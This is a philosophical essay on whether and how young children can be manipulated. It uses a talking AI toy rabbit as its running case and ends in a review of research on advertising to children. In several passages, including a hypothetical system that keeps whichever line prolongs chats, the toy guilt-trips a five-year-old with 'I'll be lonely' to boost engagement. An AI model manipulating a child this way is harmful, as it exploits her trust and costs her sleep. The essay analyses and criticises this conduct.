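In a 1986 book on informed consent, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe manipulation that works by pressure. In their example, a doctor makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced she needs it but takes it to stay on good terms with him. This falls short of coercion, because she could refuse without great difficulty, but it isn't persuasion either.

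This account fits nagging and emotional blackmail well. But Iago manipulated Othello with hardly any pressure, and most philosophers who write about pressure regard it as only one form of manipulation. Of the toy's replies, only the plea applies pressure. Parents use pressure too, for example when a father says he will be cross if his daughter gets out of bed again.

How much pressure a sentence exerts depends on the listener. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver reserve the word "coercion" for incentives so strong that it would be unreasonable to expect any rational person to resist them. A rational adult can easily resist a plea from a stuffed rabbit, but a tired five-year-old who thinks she might lose a friend may find it almost impossible. The same plea could therefore be mild pressure for her mother and close to coercion for the child. A baby doesn't know that people can withdraw their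 friendship, so nobody can use that threat against it.

Noggle's book *Manipulation* (2025) covers tactics from flattery and misdirection to nagging and emotional blackmail. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he now defines them all as influence that works by inducing a mistake. Trickery leads to a faulty belief or feeling, and pressure leads to *akrasia*, or acting against your own judgement about what is best. A father makes this second kind of mistake when he buys his son a phone to stop the nagging, although he thinks the boy shouldn't have one.

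Giving in to pressure may not always be a mistake. If Hansel really will sulk for a week, Gretel may sensibly judge that Lebanese food isn't worth it. Cohen has questioned this part of the theory, and it probably needs the most defence.

The girl could make either kind of mistake. She might stay up because she can't bear to leave the rabbit, even though she thinks she ought to go to bed, which would be akrasia. Or she might believe the rabbit and decide that a good friend would stay, which would be a mistaken belief rather than a failure of will. A toddler has hardly any settled judgements about what is best, so it is hard to see how he could act against them, which leaves only mistaken beliefs and feelings.

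### Turning a child's reasons against her

Another group of definitions concerns reasons. Massimo Renzo (2025) holds that a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to her own reasons for acting. The person manipulated then either fails to do what she has reason to do or does it for the wrong reason. The manipulator exploits her ability to reason rather than bypassing it.

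Suppose a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back, and a friend tricks her into staying away. She does what she has reason to do, but because of the trick rather than her reasons. On Renzo's view, the friend has manipulated her, even though he did it for her good. The same would be true of a father who tells his daughter that the playground is closed so that she will come home for dinner.

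One difficulty for such definitions is that there are many kinds of reasons. The girl may think she has a reason to stay up, because her friend is lonely, but have a better reason to go to bed that she doesn't see. Until we know which reasons count, we can't say whether someone has interfered with her response to them.

This view also has the odd result that a baby who doesn't yet reason about what to do may be impossible to manipulate, because manipulation is supposed to turn someone's reasoning against her. A carer who kept such a baby awake for fun would be doing something bad, but it might not count as manipulation.

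At five, the girl is no longer in that position. The plea works because she is kind and knows that friends shouldn't desert each other. A child who didn't care about the rabbit would go to bed. Renzo's description therefore fits the plea better than it fits any other reply, because her own good sense about friendship keeps her up.

Gorin (2014) argues in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* that people can manipulate others by giving them only good reasons. In his example, someone plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months' time. To win your trust, he spends the two months giving you sensible advice and sound arguments. He then has to leave the country and never tells the lie. Your reasoning has worked perfectly and you have gained from the exchange, yet Gorin thinks the man was manipulating you all along.

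A company could do this with the best of the four replies. It might program the rabbit to say "Go and tell your dad" every night for two months because parents who trust a toy are more likely to buy an expensive subscription later. If Gorin is right, the good advice the girl receives is part of a manipulation. Others might say that the plan is manipulative but each night's advice is not. Either way, we can't rule out manipulation from the wording of a reply alone.

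Gorin later described manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. The man in the example gives good advice, but he would have given bad advice just as readily if it had earned him more trust.

### Not caring whether the listener understands

Klenk's definition develops this thought. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk argues that manipulators are negligent. They choose a method because it works, without caring whether it helps the other person see her reasons. He states this with two conditions, which in plainer words are:

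- If the method had not revealed reasons to the listener, the speaker would have chosen a different one.
- If the speaker uses the method, it does reveal reasons to the listener.

Someone who breaks either condition is manipulating. This definition covers the nagging teenager, the terrible cook and the cafeteria manager. It also makes manipulation similar to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, which is talk by someone who doesn't care whether it is true.

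The father who tells his daughter "You're sad because your hamster died" passes Klenk's test if he says it to help her understand. He fails if he would have said anything to stop the crying, even if he uses the same words. He probably also fails when he sings the sheep song, since he picks it because it works. Klenk allows that a picture or a display of emotion can reveal reasons. A calm voice may show a frightened child that there is nothing to fear, but it is hard to argue that counting sheep does.

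Hardly any method can reveal reasons to a baby, so nearly everything a parent does would break the second condition. Klenk accepts something close to this, saying that parents may quite often manipulate young children because they just want them to do something and don't lay out the reasons. He doesn't think this is always wrong, but suggests it becomes less acceptable as children become more capable. This would explain why a song that is kind to a five-year-old might insult an eleven-year-old.

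He also says that what a speaker ought to do depends on the listener's attributes. One could use this to soften the definition, so that a speaker had to reveal only as much as the child could grasp. A father singing to a baby would then meet the standard, but a toy that pleaded with a five-year-old would not, because it could easily have told her that it was time for bed.

### The cluster view

Shlomo Cohen argued in a 2025 book that no list of necessary and sufficient conditions will ever work. He thinks that we call an influence manipulation when it seems apt to compare it to operating a machine. Several features make the comparison more apt, and none of them is essential:

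- The influencer intends to work the person like a mechanism.
- The influence gets "into the target's head".
- It exploits a psychological vulnerability.
- It isn't transparent.
- It has effects that the person doesn't want.
- It differs from what people would expect in the situation.

The plea has most of these features. It exploits the girl's grief, its purpose is hidden from her, it leaves her short of sleep, and parents don't expect a stuffed rabbit to need company. The song's purpose is also hard for her to see, and she is just as vulnerable when she hears it, but people expect songs at bedtime and she will probably be glad of this one. A young listener always raises the score, because children are vulnerable and can't see most motives, so the last two features have to distinguish a lullaby from a trick.

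The table applies each definition to the girl's case, assuming that the speaker knows the rabbit won't be lonely and wants to calm her in every reply except the plea.

| Manipulation is | Naming the feeling | Song | Kind untruth | Plea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Yes, in part | Yes | Yes | Yes, because the motive is hidden from her |
| Trickery | No | No | Yes, though perhaps not for Barnhill | Yes |
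| Pressure | No | No | No | Yes |
| Inducing a mistake | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Interfering with her response to reasons | No | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| Not caring whether she sees reasons | Only if the speaker picks it just because it works | Probably | Probably | Yes |
| A cluster of features | Hardly | Slightly | Somewhat | Strongly |

The plea counts as manipulation under all the definitions, though for different reasons. The definitions differ most on the song and the untruth, which are also the replies parents would argue about.

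### Is soothing a harmless kind of manipulation?

Cohen accepts that much ordinary comfort is manipulation, such as using non-rational means to quell someone's insecurities so that a conversation goes more easily. By the same reasoning, a father who hums to his daughter until she stops worrying is manipulating her. But Cohen denies that this is a criticism, because he thinks manipulation is "not even typically bad" and seems bad only because people think of the worst examples.

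Cohen argues in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation* that no feature that could make manipulation wrong, such as deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case. He also argues that manipulation is a "social lubricant" that helps people cooperate and understand each other when reasoning would be useless or make things worse, and that human life would go badly without it.

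Small children are perhaps the best evidence for this second argument. Nobody can reason a two-year-old out of a tantrum, and a parent who refused to try anything else would be a bad parent. Cohen's view also fits the fact that a salesman and a father may use the same techniques, such as lowering their voices, smiling and changing the subject at the right moment. If we call it manipulation when the salesman does it, we should explain why we use a different word for the father.

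However, something can be indispensable and still be bad in itself. Children need injections, and doctors should still avoid the pain if they can. We couldn't live without manipulation, but that doesn't prove there is nothing to regret about it. Whether manipulation is "typically" bad also depends on what we count as manipulation. If every reassuring smile counts, most manipulation is bound to be harmless.

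Ordinary usage also counts against Cohen. "He manipulated his daughter into going to sleep" sounds like an accusation, and a listener would want to know what he had done. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a neutral definition only postpones the moral question, since we would still have to explain what makes the wrongful cases wrong.

The disagreement is partly about what the word "manipulation" means. A scientist comparing how parents and advertisers influence children might prefer Cohen's broad sense, because it doesn't prejudge the result. A narrower sense seems more useful for deciding what a toy may say to a child. A rule against manipulation in Cohen's sense would forbid lullabies unless it also specified which manipulation was acceptable, and that was the original question.

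The argument is still going on. De Marco and Davies, in *Manipulation*, announced a debate between Noggle and Cohen in the *Journal of Practical Ethics*, with four other philosophers due to comment in March 2027.

### Cheering people up when they don't want it

Even sincere attempts to make someone feel better can go wrong. Kate Manne's *On Leaving Well Enough Alone* (2012), a workshop paper presented at Bowling Green State University, is about such cases. Her main example is the French film *Amélie*, whose heroine secretly arranges other people's happiness. Amélie sets up a love affair between two people who haven't asked for one, and convinces a widow that the husband who abandoned her had wanted to come back before he died.

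Amélie means well, and on the surface most of the results are good. But Manne finds her behaviour "creepy rather than cute", and thinks the people she managed would have a fair complaint if they found out. The widow's case is very like the story about the sleeping hamster. In both, a speaker who gains little or nothing tells the listener a consoling falsehood about someone they have lost.

Manne says that soothing someone, cheering them up and making them laugh are often innocent and even admirable, although they appeal to feelings and not to reasons. They are acceptable because the other person is open to being moved in this way by this particular person, who pays attention to whether they still are. Manipulators instead treat people as playthings to arrange as they like.

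Her explanation rests on what she calls the *veto power* view of well-being, which holds that pleasures and other good things benefit you only if you are willing to have them. If you don't want a love affair this year, a friend who engineers one does you no good, however blissful it is. A surprise party is different, because your friends can reasonably assume that you would welcome it.

Manne writes about adults, and the veto can't apply to small children unchanged. A child who refuses medicine still benefits from it, and parents override many refusals every day. But a weaker version of the veto seems right for comfort, because a child may need medicine but rarely needs to be cheerful. If the girl pushes her father away when he starts to sing, or says she wants to talk about the hamster, he should probably stop singing.

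Openness is especially useful with young listeners because a speaker can see it. A baby shows whether it is open to a hug by relaxing into it or arching its back, even though it knows nothing about motives. A toy with only a microphone could detect the girl saying "stop", but it would miss many other signs, such as her turning her face to the wall.

But openness alone doesn't protect the girl. She might be very open to the plea because she likes to be needed, and she might be glad to hear that her hamster is asleep. A willing adult usually understands roughly what she is agreeing to. With a child, we can tell from her willingness that the comfort isn't being forced on her, but we can tell much less about whether it is good for her.

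### Manipulation without intent

Most of these definitions assume a manipulator who intends something, and Noggle's 1996 account makes the intention essential. This makes them hard to apply to the rabbit, since perhaps nobody decided that it should plead with children, and the language model may have no intentions.

Human manipulators don't always have clear intentions. Marcia Baron argues that you can manipulate someone just by aiming to get them to do what you want and being reckless about how you do it. You needn't realise that you have this aim. Manne gives the example of Joan, whose relatives pay her less attention than she thinks they should. Joan sends them extravagant presents, which make them feel guilty. She doesn't consciously mean to cause guilt, and would probably be hurt by the suggestion, but it seems fair to call the presents manipulative.

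A four-year-old who bursts into tears whenever her brother gets a turn may be manipulating her parents long before she can form a plan about their beliefs. Noggle (1996) resists this conclusion for at least some sulking, because he thinks many children who sulk really believe they deserve the attention and so aren't trying to lead anyone astray.

With software, the problem often comes from automatic selection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical algorithm that tries different notifications and content and keeps whatever increases engagement. Suppose a toy company's system tests two ways of ending a bedtime chat, "Good night" and "I'll be lonely". Children who hear "I'll be lonely" keep talking for four minutes longer, so the system uses that line in every toy. The toys now use guilt to keep five-year-olds talking, though no employee wrote a rule to do this or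 read the test result.

Philosophers have proposed several ways to describe such cases:

- **Manipulation needs no intention.** The toy manipulates the girl, whatever is or isn't going on inside it. This protects her best, but it needs some other limit, because a thunderstorm can also frighten a child into staying indoors.
- **Manipulation always needs intention.** The toy then can't manipulate anyone. A company could escape the charge by making sure that no employee ever looked at what its system had learned.
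- **Software manipulates only in a looser sense.** Jessica Pepp and colleagues take this line, and Sven Nyholm speaks of "manipulation-like" influence. This is cautious, but it doesn't tell us whether the looser kind is any less objectionable.
- **The system shows no concern for how its influence works.** Klenk's definition applies directly here. A system that selects replies only for the minutes they add has no regard for whether they help the child see her reasons.
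- **The designers took too little care.** The toy manipulates because the people who built it didn't do enough to prevent it, even if they never wanted it to happen.

The last option seems the most useful for deciding whom to blame. It is close to Baron's description of recklessness, since the company wants longer conversations and doesn't check how the toy gets them. It also allows for degrees of carelessness, since a company that tested its toy with grieving children and missed one bad sentence was less careless than one that rewarded the model for long sessions and never read a transcript.

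We can ask whether the girl was manipulated without asking whether anyone is to blame. Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, distinguishes the conditions for manipulating from those for being manipulated. He argues that behaviour is manipulated when an injustice explains it in the right way. If Iago had been a robot, Othello would have had the same false belief about his wife and much the same complaint about how he came to have it. So technology can leave people manipulated even if it has no intentions.

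This is attractive in the girl's case, because the lost sleep and the guilt are the same whether a person, a program or nobody in particular chose the words. But we must already know that the plea does her an injustice. That is easy to establish for Othello, since Iago lied to him and meant him harm, but for a five-year-old it depends on what people owe to someone who can't yet direct her own life. Philosophers who think manipulation is wrong because it takes away autonomy may find it hard to say what that is.

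## Whether a listener without full autonomy can be wronged

A sceptic could turn that difficulty into an argument that manipulating a small child is not wrong in the way that manipulating an adult is. Autonomy means governing yourself, by making choices that express values of your own. The argument has two premises:

1. Manipulation is wrong, as manipulation, only because it undermines autonomous choice.
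2. Young children do not yet choose autonomously.

If both are true, manipulating a young child is not wrong as manipulation, because the child does not yet have the autonomy that manipulation violates.

The sceptic can still object to anyone who frightens a child or keeps her up half the night, because that harms her. But suppose the plea keeps the girl talking for only three minutes and she then sleeps as well as ever. The sceptic has to say the girl has no complaint, although her mother would have one if an app played the same trick on her. Most people would probably think it worse to trick the child.

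### Whether the wrong lies in lost autonomy

The first premise explains how manipulating someone for her own good can wrong her. Harm can't explain that, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that hardly anyone defends the view that manipulation is wrong only when it harms its target.

Autonomy doesn't easily explain every case either. The encyclopedia describes a hypothetical teacher who manipulates a student into taking a course that later gives her more careers to choose from and makes her better at examining her own views. She ends up more autonomous, but it still seems that the teacher should have found an honest way to persuade her. A defender of the premise can answer that the teacher reduced her autonomy for a while, even though it grew in the long run.

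Sarah Buss (2005) raises a more serious challenge. She points out that manipulators usually don't take away their targets' choices, and rely on them to choose. She also denies that an autonomous person would reject all manipulation, since much of it is harmless or even valuable. Her main example is romance, which often involves a good deal of manipulation.

One reply, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that false information makes people less able to achieve the ends they have chosen, which is a loss of autonomy of some kind. This applies even to a five-year-old. The girl had the simple aim of going to bed, and the plea makes that harder by giving her false information about the rabbit.

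Other philosophers think manipulation is wrong because it treats people as things. Claudia Mills writes that a manipulator sees reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers". This idea goes back to Kant, who held that we must never treat people merely as means. Respect would not protect a baby if it meant reasoning with him, but the objection to using people as tools still applies, because it requires only that the child have interests of his own. If a man wakes his baby son so that the crying will get the family to the front of a queue, he is using the boy, even though the boy has no reasons or plans to interfere with.

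Massimo Renzo extends the Kantian complaint to manipulation for the target's own good, because the manipulator still imposes an end on her. That is plausible for adults, but parents routinely impose ends on small children, such as clean teeth and an early bedtime. When the listener is five, it seems better to object only if the speaker uses her for purposes unrelated to her good.

Sophie Gibert (2023) rejects the first premise. She denies that worsening someone's reasoning is wrong in itself, and gives three examples, which Parmer (2024) describes in an unpublished reply, *Manipulation in Work and Play*. A saleswoman shows a customer expensive suits first so that he will pay more for a tie. A lawyer chooses an expert witness who will charm the jury. A basketball player taunts an opponent into taking risky shots. Gibert thinks none of these people wrongs anyone. In her view, when manipulation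 is wrong, it is wrong because it infringes some other right against interference.

Gibert (Soziopolis, *Philosophy & Public Affairs 51 (2023), 4*) opens her paper by leaving open whether these rights rest on the capacity for autonomous action. If they can rest on something else, such as a person's interests, a child could have them long before she is autonomous. One of Gibert's cases suggests a right that would matter to the girl. Molly wants to date Tom, so she tells him truthfully that her friend Sue has only ever dated tall men, hoping he will wrongly conclude that Sue isn't interested. Gibert says this wrongs Tom because he has a right not to be misled.

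Parmer objects that Gibert offers no general theory of these rights, so adding a right against being misled looks ad hoc. He also asks why, if she is correct, people so often complain about manipulation itself. He doubts her examples too, because judges can exclude misleading evidence and rugby referees can penalise a player who fakes an injury, so people do not simply accept such tricks. Even where people do accept them, he thinks manipulation may be wrong by default, and that the conventions of a contest can remove the objection, as the conventions of boxing do for knocking someone out.

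The complaint about the missing theory seems fair, because until someone lists the rights, we can't say which of the toy's replies infringe them. But it doesn't show that Gibert is wrong. Parmer's point about contests would leave the girl fully protected, because a child talking to a toy in bed has not entered a contest and is too young to agree to the rules of one.

A speaker in the Society for Applied Philosophy's *Abstracts SAP Annual Conference 2026* (2026) takes a position between the two. The speaker agrees with Gibert that bypassing or even worsening someone's reasoning isn't always wrong, at least where people have adequate defences, but proposes a separate right to mental integrity. This right protects us from intrusions that neither our consent nor a morally authoritative social convention permits.

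This suits the girl's case well. She has few defences and can't give meaningful consent, so the judgement depends entirely on the conventions. Singing to children at bedtime is an old and well-tested convention, while no convention allows a company to make a child feel guilty about going to sleep. But it is hard to say what gives a convention moral authority, since many families also have a custom of threatening children with the police.

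Manipulation therefore seems to be wrong for more than one reason. *Evaluating Manipulation* (Sunstein, 2025) argues that it fails to respect people's agency, dignity and autonomy, and that it displaces the choices of those whose lives are at stake. The second reason usually counts for less with small children, because they often choose badly. But the girl had made a sensible choice before the rabbit spoke, and the company knows much less about what is good for her than her father does.

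### How much autonomy a child has

Tamar Schapiro gives the best-known defence of something like the second premise. She argues that children don't yet have wills of their own, so overriding their wishes doesn't override a will. However clever a child is, she is "not fully herself", rather as an adult may not be during a depressive episode. Schapiro allows that children gain autonomy one area at a time. A two-year-old, for example, might be free to pick her pyjamas as long as they suit the weather.

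In *Treating like a child*, Schroeder (2020) thinks even this draws the lines in the wrong places. Schapiro describes adolescents as still searching for themselves, but so are many people in their twenties and executives having a midlife crisis, and nobody concludes that we may manage their lives for them.

Schroeder also thinks autonomy varies from one choice to the next within the same area. His four-year-old son can choose a toy for himself. But the boy and his sister often fight over a single toy in a house with thousands, because each wants whatever the other has. When the boy chooses out of jealousy, Schroeder can steer him towards another toy without interfering with his autonomy.

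On this view, we should ask whether the girl was choosing for herself at that moment. She probably was when she said she had to go to bed, at least as much as anyone who keeps to a sensible routine. If she stays because she feels guilty about the rabbit, the choice is less her own. The plea would then affect her roughly as jealousy affects Schroeder's son.

Noggle, in *Special Agents*, describes more exactly what a child lacks. Children set themselves goals and pursue them, which makes them agents and not just creatures with needs. But they can't yet identify with the people they will become. Noggle says a child's future self really is a stranger to her, whereas an imprudent adult only treats hers as one. Children's deepest concerns change quickly, and they haven't lived long enough to know how much they will change.

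Parents therefore have to supply what Noggle calls "prudence by proxy". He is thinking mostly of years and decades, but the same applies to bedtime. The girl knows that she has to go to bed, but tomorrow's tiredness is much less real to her than the rabbit's sadness is now. The plea exploits this weakness, which a father should make up for.

*Leave them kids alone* (Bagattini, 2025) reports Kalle Grill's argument that our reasons for respecting an adult's will apply to children too, so something of moral value is lost when we overrule a child, even if we are right to do it. That seems right for a five-year-old who wants to wear her swimming costume to a wedding. Her parents may well refuse, but they should feel some regret.

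So the second premise is too simple when applied to a five-year-old, who has some autonomy that a manipulator can undermine. It seems much more plausible for a baby, and perhaps for an older child who is too exhausted to think.

### Wrongs that don't depend on autonomy

Even a baby can be harmed. If a toy keeps a child awake or teaches her to fear sleep, she has a complaint that doesn't depend on how well she chooses. But harm doesn't cover cases where she loses three minutes and suffers no ill effects, and it is often hard to link a single bad evening to lasting damage.

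A speaker might answer that the influence was for the child's own good. This defence appeals to *paternalism*, which means influencing what someone does for her benefit because you think she would otherwise choose badly. It works best when the adult makes up for something the child can't do. For example, a father who takes scissors from a toddler is judging a danger that the toddler can't judge for herself.

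Paternalism is harder to defend when it doesn't make up for something the child lacks. Suppose a boy's parents never tell him about illness, death or money, because they want his childhood to be carefree. He may enjoy it very much and still reach eighteen unprepared for adult life. His parents meant well, and he was a child, but he still has good reason to object. The story about the sleeping hamster does the same thing on a very small scale, and it would matter more if the family told such a story about every death.

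Paternalism doesn't justify the plea. Harry Brighouse, whom Bagattini quotes, says that a paternalist is "not to be guided by his or her own interests" and must act on an honest view of the child's interests. A company that makes a child feel guilty to increase use of its product can't claim to be doing that.

Other philosophers appeal to the adult the child will become. In 1980 Joel Feinberg coined the phrase "the child's right to an open future" for rights that children have because they will one day be autonomous adults. Closing off an important option now would wrong that adult, even if the child doesn't mind. This answers the sceptic's bicycle example, because a thief can still take the money a child is saving for a bicycle she doesn't yet have. One plea at bedtime closes off very little, but hundreds might close off more if they changed what the child expects of friends.

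*Is It Morally Permissible for Parents to Attempt to Convince Their Children* (Hohl, 2025) sets out a stronger demand made by Matthew Clayton. He holds that a child must grow up able to run her own life, and that other people also violate her independence if they decide during her childhood what ends she should pursue, since she can't consent and will have reason to contest the decision later. He therefore wants parents to stay neutral between rival views of how to live, such as religions. Their motives matter too. If one family feeds its children meat for a balanced diet and another does so to turn them into committed meat-eaters, Clayton objects only to the second.

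Many parents would find this much too strict. Tim Fowler adds that children will be influenced anyway, so if parents hold back, consumer culture may shape them instead. This is a real worry when a child has a talking toy in the bedroom.

Hohl replies to Clayton that trying to convince a child is different from setting her ends for her. Parents may do the first if they:

- encourage the child to reflect
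- argue truthfully
- show respect for other views
- don't use the child for their own purposes
- don't threaten sanctions

Parents must also make sure that their child meets significant influences outside the parents' control. A mother may therefore tell her daughter that eating animals is wrong and explain why, but she may not threaten to love her less if she eats a sausage, or keep her away from everyone who eats meat.

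Hohl's conditions concern values on which reasonable people disagree, so they don't apply directly to a song or a hug. But the plea does teach the girl something about friendship, and teaches it badly, because it gives her nothing to reflect on, uses her, and makes the rabbit's unhappiness a penalty for leaving.

The last kind of wrong comes from the relationship between speaker and child. Patricia Greenspan observes that autonomy is less central in small personal relationships, although it still sets limits on them. She suggests that wrongful manipulation violates the terms of the relationship between the manipulator and the person manipulated. This explains a good deal about how small children can be wronged, because they live almost entirely in small personal relationships.

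Suppose a nanny tells a child that she will be heartbroken if his parents hire someone else, so that he will beg them to keep her. He likes her and she is good at her job, so he may be no worse off. She has still wronged him, because his parents hired her to look after him and she used his affection for her to keep her job.

Schroeder gives a related account of who may treat a child paternalistically. He argues that paternalism means treating someone as if you were her parent, so it is wrong mainly when you are nothing like one. Parents have what he calls a committed, forward-looking relationship of influence with their children. They shape who the child becomes, expect to go on doing so for years, and have committed themselves to it. Grandparents and coaches have this relationship to a smaller degree, and strangers don't have it at all.

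Other carers can qualify if their role is similar enough to a parent's. Amy Mullin, whom Schroeder quotes, counts even a paid carer as a parent for her purposes if the carer has long-term responsibility for the child and others recognise that responsibility. But Mullin also argues that parents' authority has sharp limits.

A toy that talks to a child every night for two years could easily have the influence. The commitment is less certain, since a company can end the service when it stops making money. But by selling the rabbit as a bedtime friend, the company encourages the girl to trust it as she would trust someone who looks after her. It seems fair to hold the company to a carer's duty not to exploit that trust, even though it has not earned a parent's freedom to manage her.

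### Would she approve when she is older?

Asking what the girl would think at twelve is an informal version of the test of later endorsement. Under this test, influence on a child is acceptable if she would approve of it once she has grown up. The test takes her own view into account without treating her as an adult now, and it permits things like bedtimes and vaccinations.

Schroeder's theory supports the test in its strongest form. His seven-year-old daughter asked him to help her write a book. She would probably have forgotten about it, but he took her at her word and pressed her to find time for it, sometimes by letting her stay up late. After a few weeks, she was the one pressing him. He thinks his pressure helped make the ambition her own, so it supported her autonomy instead of overriding it.

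His more extreme case is Earl Woods, who introduced his son Tiger to golf before the age of two and made him practise on days when Tiger would rather have stayed in bed. If the adult Tiger is proud of that early effort, his pride suggests that the effort was his own, because this kind of pride only makes sense for something that is one's own. On this account, Tiger's later endorsement is a sign that his father helped to form the person whose choices these turned out to be, and not only that Tiger has forgiven him.

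Schroeder calls such parenting a bet, one that a thousand other golfing fathers may have made and lost. He allows that a parent can wrong a child by taking an improper risk with her autonomy. So whether the parent wronged her must depend on the odds at the time as well as the result. If nine children out of ten grew up to hate what their fathers had put them through, the tenth child's pride would not show that her father had been right to try.

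The main problem with the test is that influence can produce the approval. Schroeder himself points out that parents can groom children to be happy with their place in a hierarchy of race, gender or class. A rabbit that pleaded every night for years might raise a girl who thinks love means never leaving and remembers the pleas fondly. The test becomes easier to pass the more thoroughly a speaker shapes a child, when it should become harder.

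One repair is to ask whether her approval would survive learning how the influence worked. Dowding and Oprea (2024), in *Manipulation in Politics and Public Policy*, propose a "hypothetical disclosure test" for measuring how manipulative an influence is, and a similar test would help here. At twelve, the girl would need to know what the speaker wanted, whether the words were true, and who gained. Many tricks would fail this test at once, because they work only on people who don't know about them. But disclosure can't undo years of shaping. A woman whose parents raised her to obey men may learn exactly how they did it and conclude that they were good parents.

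A second repair is to consider how the influence affected her ability to disapprove. In *Special Agents*, Noggle accepts that parents may give a child their own values to start with, because nobody can choose values without already having some, but holds that they have no right to make her closed-minded or deny her the skills of critical thought. Her approval should then count for little if the influence weakened those skills. Hohl's demand for influences outside the parents' control also supports her ability to disapprove, because it is hard to see what was odd about your childhood until you have learned about other people's.

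A third repair draws on Noggle's comparison of a parent to someone who must plan for a person without knowing what she will care about. The sensible policy is to keep her options open and provide things that are useful in almost any life. The test could likewise require that the girl would approve of the influence whatever kind of person she became, including someone it had never affected. Such a person is easy enough to imagine if the influence is a single sentence at bedtime, but the idea makes little sense for a whole upbringing, because without one she would never become someone who could approve or disapprove.

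A person can also be grateful for a result without approving of the method. A pianist may be very glad she can play and still think her father should not have told her that her teacher would die of disappointment if she quit.

Even with these repairs, later endorsement seems better as evidence of whether a child was wronged than as an explanation of why. If someone mistreats a child who dies at six, the mistreatment was wrong although she never grew up to condemn it. An adult might also resent fair childhood rules for the rest of his life. But someone who does grow up can notice things she couldn't see as a child, such as who gained and whether anyone was paying attention to her.

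### The untruth and the plea

Suppose the girl's grandfather told her that the hamster was only sleeping. He wanted nothing for himself, and as her grandfather he had some freedom to decide what she heard. But he misled her when he could have comforted her with something true, so the paternalistic defence is rather weak. At twelve she would probably forgive him if she learned that he hated to see her cry and couldn't think what else to say, though some children would rather have known. Whether he wronged her depends a lot on whether he told her the truth the next day or let her go on waiting, but any wrong was slight.

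The same words are harder to defend when they come from the toy, because her father may have planned to tell her about death in his own way. Unless he asked for that story, the company has made a decision that belongs to her family. If he did, the toy is more like a babysitter following his instructions, and he should bear most of the responsibility.

The plea is wrong on more of these grounds. It misleads the girl about the rabbit, takes advantage of her weak understanding of tomorrow, and uses her kindness for the company's purposes after the company has encouraged her to trust its product. This is true even if she loses only three minutes, so she does have a complaint in the sceptic's case. It is hard to imagine her approving at twelve if she learned that the toy used that sentence because it kept children talking, unless years of hearing such sentences had led her to accept them.

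It would be different if her father picked up an ordinary stuffed rabbit and said in a squeaky voice, "I'll be lonely if you don't come to bed." He would also be using a rabbit's loneliness to get a five-year-old to do what he wants. But she can hear that it is her father talking, the game gets her to bed on time, and at twelve she would probably laugh about it.

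## What research on advertising to children shows

When the girl's father speaks for a stuffed rabbit, she can hear that he is the one talking. Advertisers also speak to children through characters, such as the cartoon tiger on a cereal box, but the child has to work out for herself that a company is behind the tiger and wants her parents' money. Psychologists have studied advertising to children since the late 1960s, longer than any other case in which skilled persuaders address listeners who can't see their motives. The British Parliament had already passed an act in 1874 to protect young people from merchants who talked them into debt.

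Most of the research concerns television. The best-known review is the *Report of the APA Task Force on Advertising and Children* (2004), written by Wilcox, Kunkel and colleagues for the American Psychological Association. They concluded that advertising aimed at children under seven or eight is "inherently unfair", because children that young tend to believe it and don't recognise that it is meant to persuade them. Later researchers have questioned these ages and the assumption that children who recognise the intent to persuade are protected from its influence.

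Marketing researchers use the term *persuasion knowledge* for what a person knows about others' attempts to persuade and how to cope with them. Marian Friestad and Peter Wright introduced the idea in 1994. They thought that once people recognise a message as an attempt to persuade them, its meaning changes for them and they detach themselves from it (Spielvogel, 2021, *A Path Toward a More Understandable Advertising Disclosure for Children*). An adult does this when she asks why an app is telling her it will be lonely. *Advertising literacy* is persuasion knowledge about advertisements.

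### What a child has to understand

Wilcox and colleagues report that children under four or five don't reliably distinguish television advertisements from programmes. Slightly older children can, but they go by surface features, explaining that advertisements are shorter or funnier. A child can notice these differences without knowing what advertisements are for.

Announcements such as "We'll be right back after these messages" generally don't help children recognise advertisements, probably because the announcements look and sound like the programme and often feature its characters. Telling an advertisement from a programme is even harder when the same character appears in both, as when Fred Flintstone advertises cereal during a break in *The Flintstones*. Children learn to recognise advertisements later on the internet, where advertisements often sit beside or inside what a child came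 for. *Children's recognition of advertisements on television and on Web pages* reports that young children are far worse at recognising advertisements on web pages than on television.

Next, the child has to understand *selling intent*, the aim of getting someone to buy. A child who thinks "they want me to buy the cereal" has understood this. *Persuasive intent*, the aim of changing what someone wants or believes, is harder to understand because it involves what one person wants another to think. The child has to think something like "they want me to believe that the cereal makes you strong, so that I'll want it."

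Children may find the very idea of selling strange. Wilcox and colleagues describe an experiment with *Sesame Street* characters in which preschoolers understood buying much earlier than selling. In another study, six-year-olds could not describe themselves favourably to improve their chances of being picked for a team. A child who hasn't yet learned to promote herself will probably find it hard to notice when a company is promoting its cereal.

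In 2005 the developmental psychologists Louis Moses and Dare Baldwin used research on theory of mind to predict when each kind of understanding could first appear. In *Research on Child Development* (2009), Moses restates these predictions and stresses that they apply under ideal conditions, such as a very simple advertisement with several clear clues to its purpose. The table compares the predicted ages with those researchers have usually found.

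| What the child can do | Earliest age predicted | Age usually found |
|---|---|---|
| Tell an advertisement from a programme | Early preschool years | 4 to 5 on television, later on web pages |
| Understand that the advertiser wants people to buy | 3 | About 8 |
| Understand that the advertiser wants to change what she wants or believes | 4 to 6 | 7 to 8 in the APA review, about 10 in later Dutch research |
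| Understand that the advertisement is biased | 6 to 8 | 8 or later, with little research |
| Use this knowledge while watching | No prediction | Often not without prompting until about 12 |

The APA review and the Dutch research differ on persuasive intent partly because they use the term differently. Wilcox and colleagues complain that many studies tested only whether children knew that an advertisement was trying to sell something. They think a mature viewer must also realise that the advertiser's interests differ from her own, that this makes the message biased, and that she should interpret it accordingly. Even at eight, children usually know only that commercials try to sell things. Understanding therefore only starts at the well-known age of seven or eight, and the evidence doesn't support a policy that assumes children can look after themselves from then on.

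The girl is five. On the most generous reading of the table, she might understand that somebody wants to sell her something if the advertisement is simple and an adult asks her about it. She would be unlikely to think of it on her own.

### Why interviews and pictures give different ages

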